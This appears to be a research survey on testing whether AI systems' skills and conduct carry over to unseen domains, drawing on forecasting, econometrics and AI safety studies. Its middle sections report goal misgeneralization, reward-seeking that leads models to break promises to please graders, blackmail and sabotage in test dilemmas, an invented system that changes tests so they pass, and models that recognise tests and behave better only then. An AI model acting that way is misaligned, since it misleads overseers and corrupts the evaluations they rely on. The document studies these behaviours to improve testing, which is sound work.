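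For a closed model, researchers can look for signs of memorisation, as Wu and colleagues did. Such signs can prove that the model trained on the test data, but their absence proves little. Yang and colleagues tried four detection scores on rainfall data that was definitely in the Chronos training files, and none did better than guessing.

### Using data from after the training cutoff

Data that did not exist when training ended cannot have been in the training set. Meyer and colleagues recommend that every observation in a forecasting test be later than the last training date of every model in the comparison. This also prevents leaks through related series.

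The main drawback of testing forecasts on events that have not happened yet is the delay. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, notes that it can take months to learn the outcomes. The test data may also stop being unseen, because the next generation of models may train on them.

New data may also be harder or easier than old data. In the rainfall study, Chronos had a lower loss on rainfall from after its release than on older rainfall from the same group of gauges. This difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training files. Comparing old and new data would have measured mostly the change in the weather records.

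Nor does a late date make the domain new: the AIME 2025 problems were new to Qwen2.5, but competition mathematics was not.

### Removing a domain from pretraining

The most direct way to establish the third claim is to pretrain a new model without the domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Researchers had often credited CLIP with recognising drawings and paintings after learning mainly from photographs. An earlier study removed close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well, but at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and similar images remained in the data.

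Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise photographs, and used it to build a training set without drawings or paintings. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on 57 million images of each kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
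| 44 million photographs and 13 million drawings and paintings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

More than half of the accuracy on drawings and paintings therefore depended on having such images in the training data. The true figure may be higher, because about 2% of the images the classifier labelled as photographs were something else, so up to a million of these may have remained in the training data.

A less demanding approach keeps the existing model and divides the test data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split the DomainBed test images into those that the pretrained model had effectively already learned and those it had not. They found that performance depended on how well the model had learned similar images in pretraining, not just on whether those images were present.

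Removing language data is harder, because models can learn part of the missing skill from other text. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games that included replies to check, but never trained them to predict those replies. One such model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But the legal reply it ranked highest was the move actually played in 64% of positions, close to the fully trained model's 68%. It had learned from the rest of the game which moves are good, but not the rule that a player must escape from check.

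When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for the missing rule, the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, using less than 1% of the data needed when training from scratch. They found a similar reduction when they restored the programming language Rust to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. So a filter that misses a small part of a domain may leave enough data for a model to learn much of it.

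Pretraining a current frontier model again for each test domain would be far too expensive, so this method is mostly limited to smaller models. It can measure how much exposure to a domain matters, but not whether an existing model has had that exposure. A useful next experiment would be to pretrain one model with a family of puzzles and another without it, train copies of both on 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments, and test all the copies on that family. If adding environments helped the second model much less, the published curves would be a poor guide to truly new domains.

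### Private and newly built domains

Test designers can also use material that was never public, such as a company's internal records, or build a domain themselves. Private records are the closest substitute for an omitted country, but permission may be hard to get, and other researchers can't inspect the test. *fev-bench* notes that organisers of tests with withheld data have to limit the number of submissions, and that researchers don't learn which series their model failed on. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, so the test may not stay private unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions.

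Building a test domain takes little work if a program can generate the tasks, like the arithmetic expressions of Wu and colleagues. But those were new items in a very old domain. To make the domain itself new, the designer has to invent rules that no existing text explains. Marosi and Antal did something like this as a control, using a fixed arbitrary code to replace the correct replies to check in chess with other moves. An untrained model learned the code about as quickly as the real rule, but models that had already learned chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the code as for the rule. An invented rule can therefore remove much of the help that earlier training gives. However, few customers have work that follows arbitrary codes, so a low score may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

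### Do unseen domains still matter?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, which is that looking for domains missing from pretraining may be pointless if pretraining covers nearly everything and developers can add any common task it missed. They accept part of this objection, since a model can be useful even if it only handles tasks close to its training data. They reply that developers should then say openly that the usual separation of training and test data no longer holds, and that filling in between known cases may not be the same as handling new ones.

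The objection is largely right for public domains. Someone who wants help with Sudoku benefits from the model having read about Sudoku, and a test that removed this knowledge would underestimate how well the model will do. For these domains, the test domain only needs to have been absent from later training.

The objection is much weaker for domains that public text can't contain, such as a law passed last month, a hospital's referral habits that exist only in private records, or a firm's own part codes, approval rules and unwritten exceptions. In terms of the panel model, pretraining can teach a model what firms or hospitals have in common and how some of their public traits matter, but not the private difference *u* of one particular firm. For a well-documented public domain, pretraining has already revealed part of *u*, so a test on public domains will tend to overstate how well the model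 does at the firm.

Better models will not necessarily close this gap. As Marosi and Antal's chess models improved at the rest of the game, those trained without the signal for check fell further behind fully trained ones. Over the range studied, the ratio between the two models' odds of choosing a legal escape over an illegal move grew about fourfold. But the models needed only a small amount of data to learn the missing rule, which suggests that a firm could close much of the gap with its own records, if it has suitable ones and is willing to share them with the developer.

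A test designer could include several private domains and report their results separately from the results for well-documented public domains. If adding training environments improved only the public results, a firm with unusual procedures would have little reason to expect the same benefit.

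## Testing whether behaviour, as well as skill, carries over

A developer cannot tell from a high score which rule the system learned, even if the score comes from a private domain that supplied no training data. Two different rules can give the same right answers in every tested domain and different answers in the next one.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to pay invoices. The intended rule is to pay the amount in the contract, and a simpler rule is to pay the amount on the invoice. At 19 of 20 firms, suppliers never make mistakes, so the two amounts always match. At the twentieth firm, suppliers overcharge on 30% of invoices. The table shows the share of correct payments under each rule.

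| Rule | 12 training firms | 7 test firms | Twentieth firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the amount in the contract | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pay the amount on the invoice | 100% | 100% | 70% |

If the twentieth firm is a future customer, the test can't distinguish between the two rules. Someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should still think so after 10,000 correct payments at the other firms, because both rules predict those payments. A single invoice that overcharges would be more informative than all of them.

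The guarantee for a model's error on the next domain still holds. If the firms are exchangeable, seven error-free test firms imply that the next firm will also be error-free with probability at least 7/8. The twentieth firm is one of the exceptions, and the guarantee provides no information about how bad the exceptions will be.

Panel data have the same problem when a regressor never varies. Suppose the model for country *i*'s growth is

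*y*ᵢ = *α* + *βx*ᵢ + *γd*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

where *d* is 1 for a country with a floating exchange rate and 0 for one with a fixed rate. If every country in the panel has a fixed rate, no number of countries or years will reveal *γ*, and forecasts for a country with a floating rate will miss by *γ* on average. In the invoice example, *d* is the share of invoices that differ from the contract, which is zero at all 19 firms.

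Regression software usually drops such a regressor and reports that it did, so the economist knows which effect can't be estimated from the panel. Training a neural network produces no such warning. The network follows one of the rules, or a mixture, for reasons unrelated to its training error, such as which rule is easier to learn.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem use CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. A program generates the levels, and in each one the character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. An agent therefore earns the same reward whether it learns to go to the coin or to go right.

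Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two rules by training agents on the usual levels and then testing them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels varied enough to teach the skill, but they did not vary the coin's position, which would have taught the intended goal.

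Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They point out that it requires fairly varied training, because an agent that has only memorised sequences of moves will fail in a new level without pursuing any goal. More varied training can therefore turn a harmless failure into competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

The right kind of variety helped a great deal. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before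 the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location. So 2% is not a general rule, and 2% of a training set of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels.

An overall success rate can hide a failure of behaviour to carry over. When coins were placed at random in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the usual levels ran past coins that were not in its way, but still collected 59.13% of all the coins. A baseline agent collected 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

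It is hard to predict which rule an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a similar game (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*).

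Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or one kind and then another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Predictions of which object an agent would reach more often, based on a single score for each object, were correct for 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Language models are also trained in stages, so a rule that a model learns early could survive later training that doesn't contradict it. But these agents were small networks in simple mazes and had no pretraining.

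### Pleasing the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning could nearly always learn an alternative rule, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores the answers. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Wherever the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions earn the same score.

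Adding environments worked in CoinRun because some of the new levels rewarded one rule and not the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards does well in all the environments, however varied they are. If a grader makes a mistake, training even favours this model over one that does what the developer intended.

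More varied training could also make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each attempt at a task adds 1 point to a skill useful only in that environment, and 0.2 points to a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The developer can run 1,000 attempts.

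| Environments | Attempts in each | Points for each specific skill | Points for the general habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Spreading the attempts over more environments leaves less practice for each specific skill, but every attempt still strengthens the general habit. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, has a similar mechanism: reward-seeking needs more environments to become dominant when it is rarer at the start. The result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested in large models, including that thinking about the grader improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as specific skills do.

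Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are also general habits, so by the same argument, varied training should strengthen them. Developers hope for this effect when they add environments. We can't tell from a rising learning curve on held-out environments how much of the gain comes from these habits and how much from better guesses about graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

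### Measuring reward-seeking

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, with different descriptions of what the grader rewards. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

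The measure is the difference in how often the two copies break the promise. Stating only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous, because a model might infer that the developer wanted the same thing. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model aimed to please.

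The main tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the change. Højmark and colleagues also gave the models invented preferences about neutral coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little during training. This suggests that the trend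 was not just a growing tendency to act on any kind of document.

The experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run, at least on these tests. It doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the later versions had more training but not a larger selection of environments. The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the increase with published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

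To test the prediction about variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model on either 16 or 256 environments, with equal computation, and apply this measure to both groups. The RLVE environments would be suitable.

### Training good conduct in one domain and testing it in another

Developers also train models directly to behave well, and can use held-out domains to test whether that training carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

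| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data differ considerably from the test, because the model advises a person who faces a dilemma instead of facing one itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but behaved badly in other situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like those in a test can therefore stop the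 test from revealing misconduct without doing much to reduce misconduct in other situations.

The advice data differed from the test, but that was not enough to make it work. Before training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. More varied environments also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools and longer instructions to some of the chat environments used in reinforcement learning, conduct in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tasks never required the tools. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

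*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, used a design closer to the held-out-unit tests in medicine. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The model did better than a baseline given the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Its behaviour on health questions improved even when they left all health and science conversations out of the training. When they trained only on health conversations, its scores improved on tests of deception and cheating in other domains.

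In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

These results are encouraging, but a model that had learned what graders of good conduct usually look for could also improve in domains left out of training. Excluding health conversations tests whether the conduct depends on the subject, but not whether it depends on a grader being present. Applying Højmark and colleagues' measure before and after this training would help separate the two explanations.

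Other attempts to train good conduct have carried over less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three models. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same, and on tasks that required the models to act, all three had similar average scores.

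Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. A mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two results may be compatible, since blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. The two studies also used documents with different content.

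### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Held-out tests on rivers or countries do not have this problem, because the test does not affect a river's flow or a country's economy. If a model does act differently in tests, adding more test domains makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it treats a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of test cases, the measured rate will be 0.1 × 20% = 2%. Testing on 1,000 domains instead of 50 would narrow the confidence interval around 2%, but the rate in real use could still be ten times as high.

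This has already affected the tests of a released model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. For an audit before the model's release, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore steered it, changing its internal activity as it ran to make it less aware of being tested.

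Tests of reward-seeking have the same weakness. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated its conflict with the users' preference as a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was in a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred. A reward-seeking model that does this looks obedient to users. The examples were chosen by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. They do help to explain why the main experiment used fine-tuning to change the models' beliefs instead.

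Researchers can estimate how often a model thinks about its grader by reading its written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions from the o3 run reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Reading the reasoning alone would therefore miss some cases. Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity, though this may miss cases too. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that such a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

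Behaviour can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Test designers can check for such effects by running the same tasks with different names, or with and without signs that the situation is artificial. If behaviour changes, the average score is a poor guide to how the model will behave in real use.

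### Designing a test of conduct

The designer should first list rules that would earn a high score in training, such as "pay the amount on the invoice", "make the tests pass" or "say what the grader likes to hear". The test then needs domains in which these rules and the intended one require different actions. A random choice of domains may include very few of these. If the rules require different actions on only 1% of 2,500 items, only 25 items provide evidence about which rule the system follows. Even if the system follows the intended rule on all 25, the 95% upper limit for its misconduct rate in such cases is about 11%, assuming the items are independent. Treating all 2,500 items as evidence would give a misleading limit of 0.12%.

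Domains of this kind are also useful in training, as the 2% of CoinRun levels showed. But if a developer trains a system on invoices that overcharge, testing it on more of them shows only that it has learned to handle that case. The test should contain a different kind of disagreement, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived.

Behaviour should be scored separately from success, because a system can succeed by following the wrong rule or fail despite an honest attempt. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end of the level without the coin. The next table makes a similar distinction for two invented systems that repair faulty programs.

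| What the system did | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program, and the tests passed | 70% | 50% |
| Changed the tests so that they passed | 0% | 20% |
| Tried to repair the program, but the tests failed | 30% | 25% |
| Tried to change the tests, but they still failed | 0% | 5% |

Both systems have a success rate of 70%, but B cheats in a quarter of its attempts. Finding this out requires examining the systems' actions with a check that played no part in training. A more capable version of B might also succeed at the cheating that now fails (last row), which would raise its success rate.

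## When deployment domains differ from the domains tested

Even when a test scores conduct as well as success, its results apply only to domains like those tested. Earlier sections gave limits for the next domain, such as a 95% chance that its error is no larger than the worst of 19 tested ones. These limits assume that the next domain is exchangeable with the tested ones. That is seldom true of a released AI system, because developers choose the test domains but customers decide where to use the system.

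### How deployment departs from testing

Developers tend to choose test domains that are easy to score. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, but not whether a negotiation went well or career advice was good. Reinforcement learning also needs a score, so systems probably get the most practice in domains that are easy to score. If so, test results will overstate how well the systems perform in other domains.

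Users also put systems to new uses. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that clients now request AI for a wider range of jobs and ask for new combinations of tasks. A developer who built a test before those requests appeared could not have drawn its domains from them.

Average error over random domains is a poor measure of the risk from adversaries, who look for weak spots, because that risk depends on the worst domains they can reach. If a system fails badly in 5% of domains, a customer with a randomly chosen domain has a 5% chance of encountering a failure, while an attacker who can try 50 independent domains has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one.

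Using an AI system can also change the setting it is used in. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI agents had come to work six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff turned to building tools to monitor them. A test in which a person reads every answer and corrects the mistakes would match how such a company worked before it adopted the agents.

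### Evidence from chosen sites

In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) measured how misleading a chosen set of sites can be, using a programme run by the company Opower. The programme mails households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, US electric utilities had tested it in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

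Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of electricity use. This error is large, since press reports relying on the early sites put the programme's savings at around 2%. In a national programme, an error of this size would equal $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

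The first ten trials were randomised and spread across the country, and Allcott adjusted for differences between households, but the utilities that went first were not representative. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more to it. Many utilities began with heavy users, who responded more, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities mostly joined late and had smaller effects, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to what the utility sent them.

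A utility that can serve only some households does best to start with the most responsive ones, and an AI company has similar reasons to start with the customers it can help most, so none of this required anyone to mislead.

Adding more test domains of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias, so the estimated average is still wrong for deployment. The same is true when models recognise a test.

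Allcott gives a medical example of how the skill of the people doing the work can differ between a test and later use. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients. Tests of AI systems have the same weakness if the developer's own engineers set up the system for the test but customers have to set it up without them.

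Site selection can also make a programme look less effective than it would be elsewhere. Allcott notes that an organisation willing to try a new programme may already run several good ones, which leaves less for the new one to add. Benchmark designers often look for tasks that current systems fail, which would make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. The Opower trials are strong evidence that site selection can bias a prediction even after many careful replications, but they cover only one programme, and the bias may differ in size or direction for AI.

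### Which domains are worth testing

Sites chosen for convenience can mislead, so a researcher could instead choose sites whose results would help predict results elsewhere. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. Each site is a migration corridor, which pairs a home district with the district where its migrants work. An earlier trial in Bangladesh had raised the amounts migrants sent, but researchers had picked its corridor partly because it looked promising.

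Gechter and colleagues asked which further trials would lead to the best decisions about where to offer the programme. They combined an economic model of migrants' choices, fitted to the first trial, with the assumption that the programme has similar effects in similar corridors. The table shows the expected gain in welfare per migrant from running trials in the best and worst pairs of corridors. On the same scale, the programme costs between 0.145 and 0.183.

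| Country | Best pair | Worst pair | Worst as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.209 | 0.197 | 94% |
| Pakistan | 0.111 | 0.103 | 93% |
| Bangladesh | 0.030 | 0.004 | 13% |

The choice of corridors matters a great deal in Bangladesh and much less in the other two countries.

They also examined two simple rules. The first was to run trials in randomly chosen corridors, then offer the programme everywhere or nowhere depending on the average result. A trial in a single corridor could be almost worthless, and with more corridors the gain stayed well below the best achievable. Some of this loss must come from making the same recommendation for every corridor, since a planner could have used these trials to make different recommendations for different places. The second rule was to run the trial where the expected effect was largest and assume the same effect elsewhere. This could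 lead to worse decisions than running no new trial.

The best single corridors were similar to many others, which is consistent with the finding of Dehejia and colleagues that a typical country predicts the rest best. Trials were also most valuable where it was unclear in advance whether the programme was worth its cost. These gains are all model predictions, so their accuracy depends on how well the model represents the relationships between corridors.

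For an AI developer, the equivalent is to test typical domains where it is unclear whether the system is good enough to use, because a test that the system is almost certain to pass will not change anyone's decision. But a forecast interval requires domains drawn at random, not chosen for their usefulness. A developer who wants both useful tests and a forecast interval could draw some domains at random, choose the others, and calculate the interval from the random ones alone.

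The easiest response to selection is to state which domains a result covers. Meager (2016), in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, combined seven randomised trials of wider access to small loans. She found that the effect on households was probably positive but small, and that each trial was reasonably informative about the others. Her method requires exchangeable sites, so she limits the conclusion to places that could plausibly have hosted such a trial, which excludes regions where no lender would work with researchers. By the same reasoning, results from a benchmark scored by programs apply only to domains for which someone could have written a scoring program.

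### Bounding how different deployment may be

A developer who cannot say how deployment domains differ from test domains may still be willing to assume a limit on how much they differ. Andrews and colleagues express this limit as a number Γ, the largest factor by which any kind of domain may be more or less likely in deployment than in testing. If Γ is 2, every kind is between half and twice as likely in deployment as in testing. If Γ is 1, every kind is equally likely in both.

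The probability that the next error falls inside the forecast interval is then at least

(2*τ* − 1)(*n* − *r*)/(*n* + Γ²)

where *n* is the number of domains with data, *r* is the number used for training and *τ* sets the percentiles at the ends of the interval. The only change from the earlier formula is that Γ² has replaced 1. In the worst case, the new domain is of a kind that is Γ times as likely in deployment as in testing, while every tested domain is of a kind that is only 1/Γ times as likely. The new domain then counts as much as Γ² tested ones.

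The first column of results below is for 44 domains, one training domain and *τ* = 0.95. The last two columns use the same reasoning for a single trained model scored on fresh domains.

| Γ | Coverage of the interval is at least | Chance that the next error is within the worst of 19 | Fresh domains needed to make that chance 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 95% | 19 |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 76 |
| 5 | 56% | 43% | 475 |

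The number of domains needed grows with the square of Γ, so guarding against even a moderate difference between testing and deployment takes many more domains.

The interval also widens, because it has to allow for every weighting of the tested domains that Γ permits. With Γ = 2, a domain with large errors may count four times as much as one with small errors, which can move the upper end from the 95th percentile of the observed errors to nearly the 99th. With Γ = 5, the upper end can be close to the largest error observed. The 56% coverage in the table is therefore for a much wider interval than the 86% coverage is.

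The developer can't estimate Γ from the test results and has to justify it from knowledge of the customers. No finite value is large enough if deployment includes a kind of domain that could never have been in the test, such as work that nobody knows how to score. Attackers are nearly as hard to cover, because an attacker who always picks from the worst 1% of domains makes those domains 100 times as likely, and with Γ = 100 the guaranteed coverage in the example falls below 1%.

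A comparison between two models can be more robust to a change of domains than an error limit for one model. In the lottery study, Andrews and colleagues calculated worst-case upper limits for prospect theory and the random forest. Prospect theory's limit was no higher than the random forest's for any Γ, on all three measures of transfer error and at every percentile from the median upwards. They then applied the same weights to both models, choosing the weights that most favoured the random forest. Prospect theory still had the lower limit for raw error from the 95.4th percentile upwards. A developer could use the same method to show that one system has smaller extreme errors than another without knowing where customers will use either system.

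### Adjusting for measured differences

If the developer knows how common each kind of domain is in deployment, reweighting the test results is better than bounding them. Suppose 80% of the test domains involve contracts, where a system fails on 10% of tasks, and 20% involve spreadsheets, where it fails on 40%. The average failure rate in the test is 16%. If the proportions are reversed among customers, the expected rate is 34%. Andrews and colleagues extend their forecast intervals to this case by weighting each tested domain by its likelihood in deployment divided by its likelihood in testing.

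Reweighting corrects only for the differences it includes. Allcott's predictions adjusted for differences between households and were still too high, because the sites also differed in other ways. Adjusting for site traits is harder, since there may be more traits than sites.

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, explain the difficulty with an example of two sites that also applies to AI. Suppose a developer tests a system in two domains. It fails on 10% of tasks in the first, where tasks are short and tools are familiar, and on 22% in the second, where tasks are long and tools are unfamiliar. Together the two traits add 12 percentage points, but the tests don't show how much each adds, so the failure rate in a new domain with long tasks and familiar tools could be almost anything.

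Scoring more tasks in the two domains would only measure the 12-point difference more precisely, but an assumption about the size of the effects does help. If neither trait can change the failure rate by more than 10 points, length must add between 2 and 10 points, so the failure rate in the new domain is between 12% and 20%.

Predictions for some new domains need no such assumption. If the effects are linear and a domain differs from the first one twice as much on both traits, its failure rate must be 10 + 2 × 12 = 34%. We can calculate this rate even though the domain is outside the range of the tested ones, but we can't calculate the rate for the domain with long tasks and familiar tools. The calculation is possible only when the new domain differs from the tested ones in a direction in which they also differ from each other.

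Boyarsky and colleagues applied this to the seven microcredit trials that Meager had combined. They held out one country at a time and predicted the effect of access to loans on household revenue in that country. The traits they used were the interest rate, the average loan size and the way lenders promoted the loans. They also included the square of each trait and the product of each pair, which makes nine terms. The six remaining countries allow only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine coefficients are undetermined, however many households each trial includes.

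Their method finds the smallest and largest effects that fit the six trials under stated assumptions, which they add one at a time:

1. No term has a coefficient larger than one standard deviation of revenue.
2. A higher interest rate does not increase the benefit of access to loans.
3. No squared or product term has a larger coefficient than any of the three traits alone.

The held-out trials found almost the same effect in Bosnia and Morocco, at 79.8 and 80.9 units of revenue. The bounds were very different.

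| Assumptions | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| First two | A range about 4,390 wide that includes zero | A range about 6,490 wide that includes zero |
| All three | 37 to 127 | −1,653 to 4,763 |

The bounds for Bosnia are narrow and contain the effect that the trial there measured, but the bounds for Morocco include both helpful and harmful effects of loans. Morocco's lending terms differed from the other countries' average mostly in ways that those countries did not differ from each other.

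The Bosnian result is weaker than it looks. The bounds are estimates, and allowing for sampling error widens them to −1,070 and 1,407. In four of seven random divisions of the data, no set of coefficients satisfied both the estimates and the assumptions. Removing any one of the six countries made the range include zero again. Using a milder version of the third assumption, which compares each product term only with the two traits it combines, had the same effect.

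An ordinary regression with fewer terms would have given one number for each country without showing any of this. The bounds show that the conclusion for Bosnia depends almost entirely on the third assumption, so a reader who doubts that assumption should doubt the conclusion. The bounds can't show whether the basic model is right, including its assumption that a higher interest rate changes the effect equally for every household.

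AI developers are often in the same position. Ten test domains may differ in task length, tools, language, user skill and how serious mistakes are, and in combinations of these. A developer who reports one adjusted score for a new domain has made assumptions like the three above. Customers can judge the score better if the developer lists those assumptions and gives the range of scores that remains possible without the most doubtful one.

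### Sampling tests from real use

A more direct remedy is to draw the test from the work people want done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's written brief and files. People compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

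The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on an update from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 41.3% for that model, which was released in November 2026.

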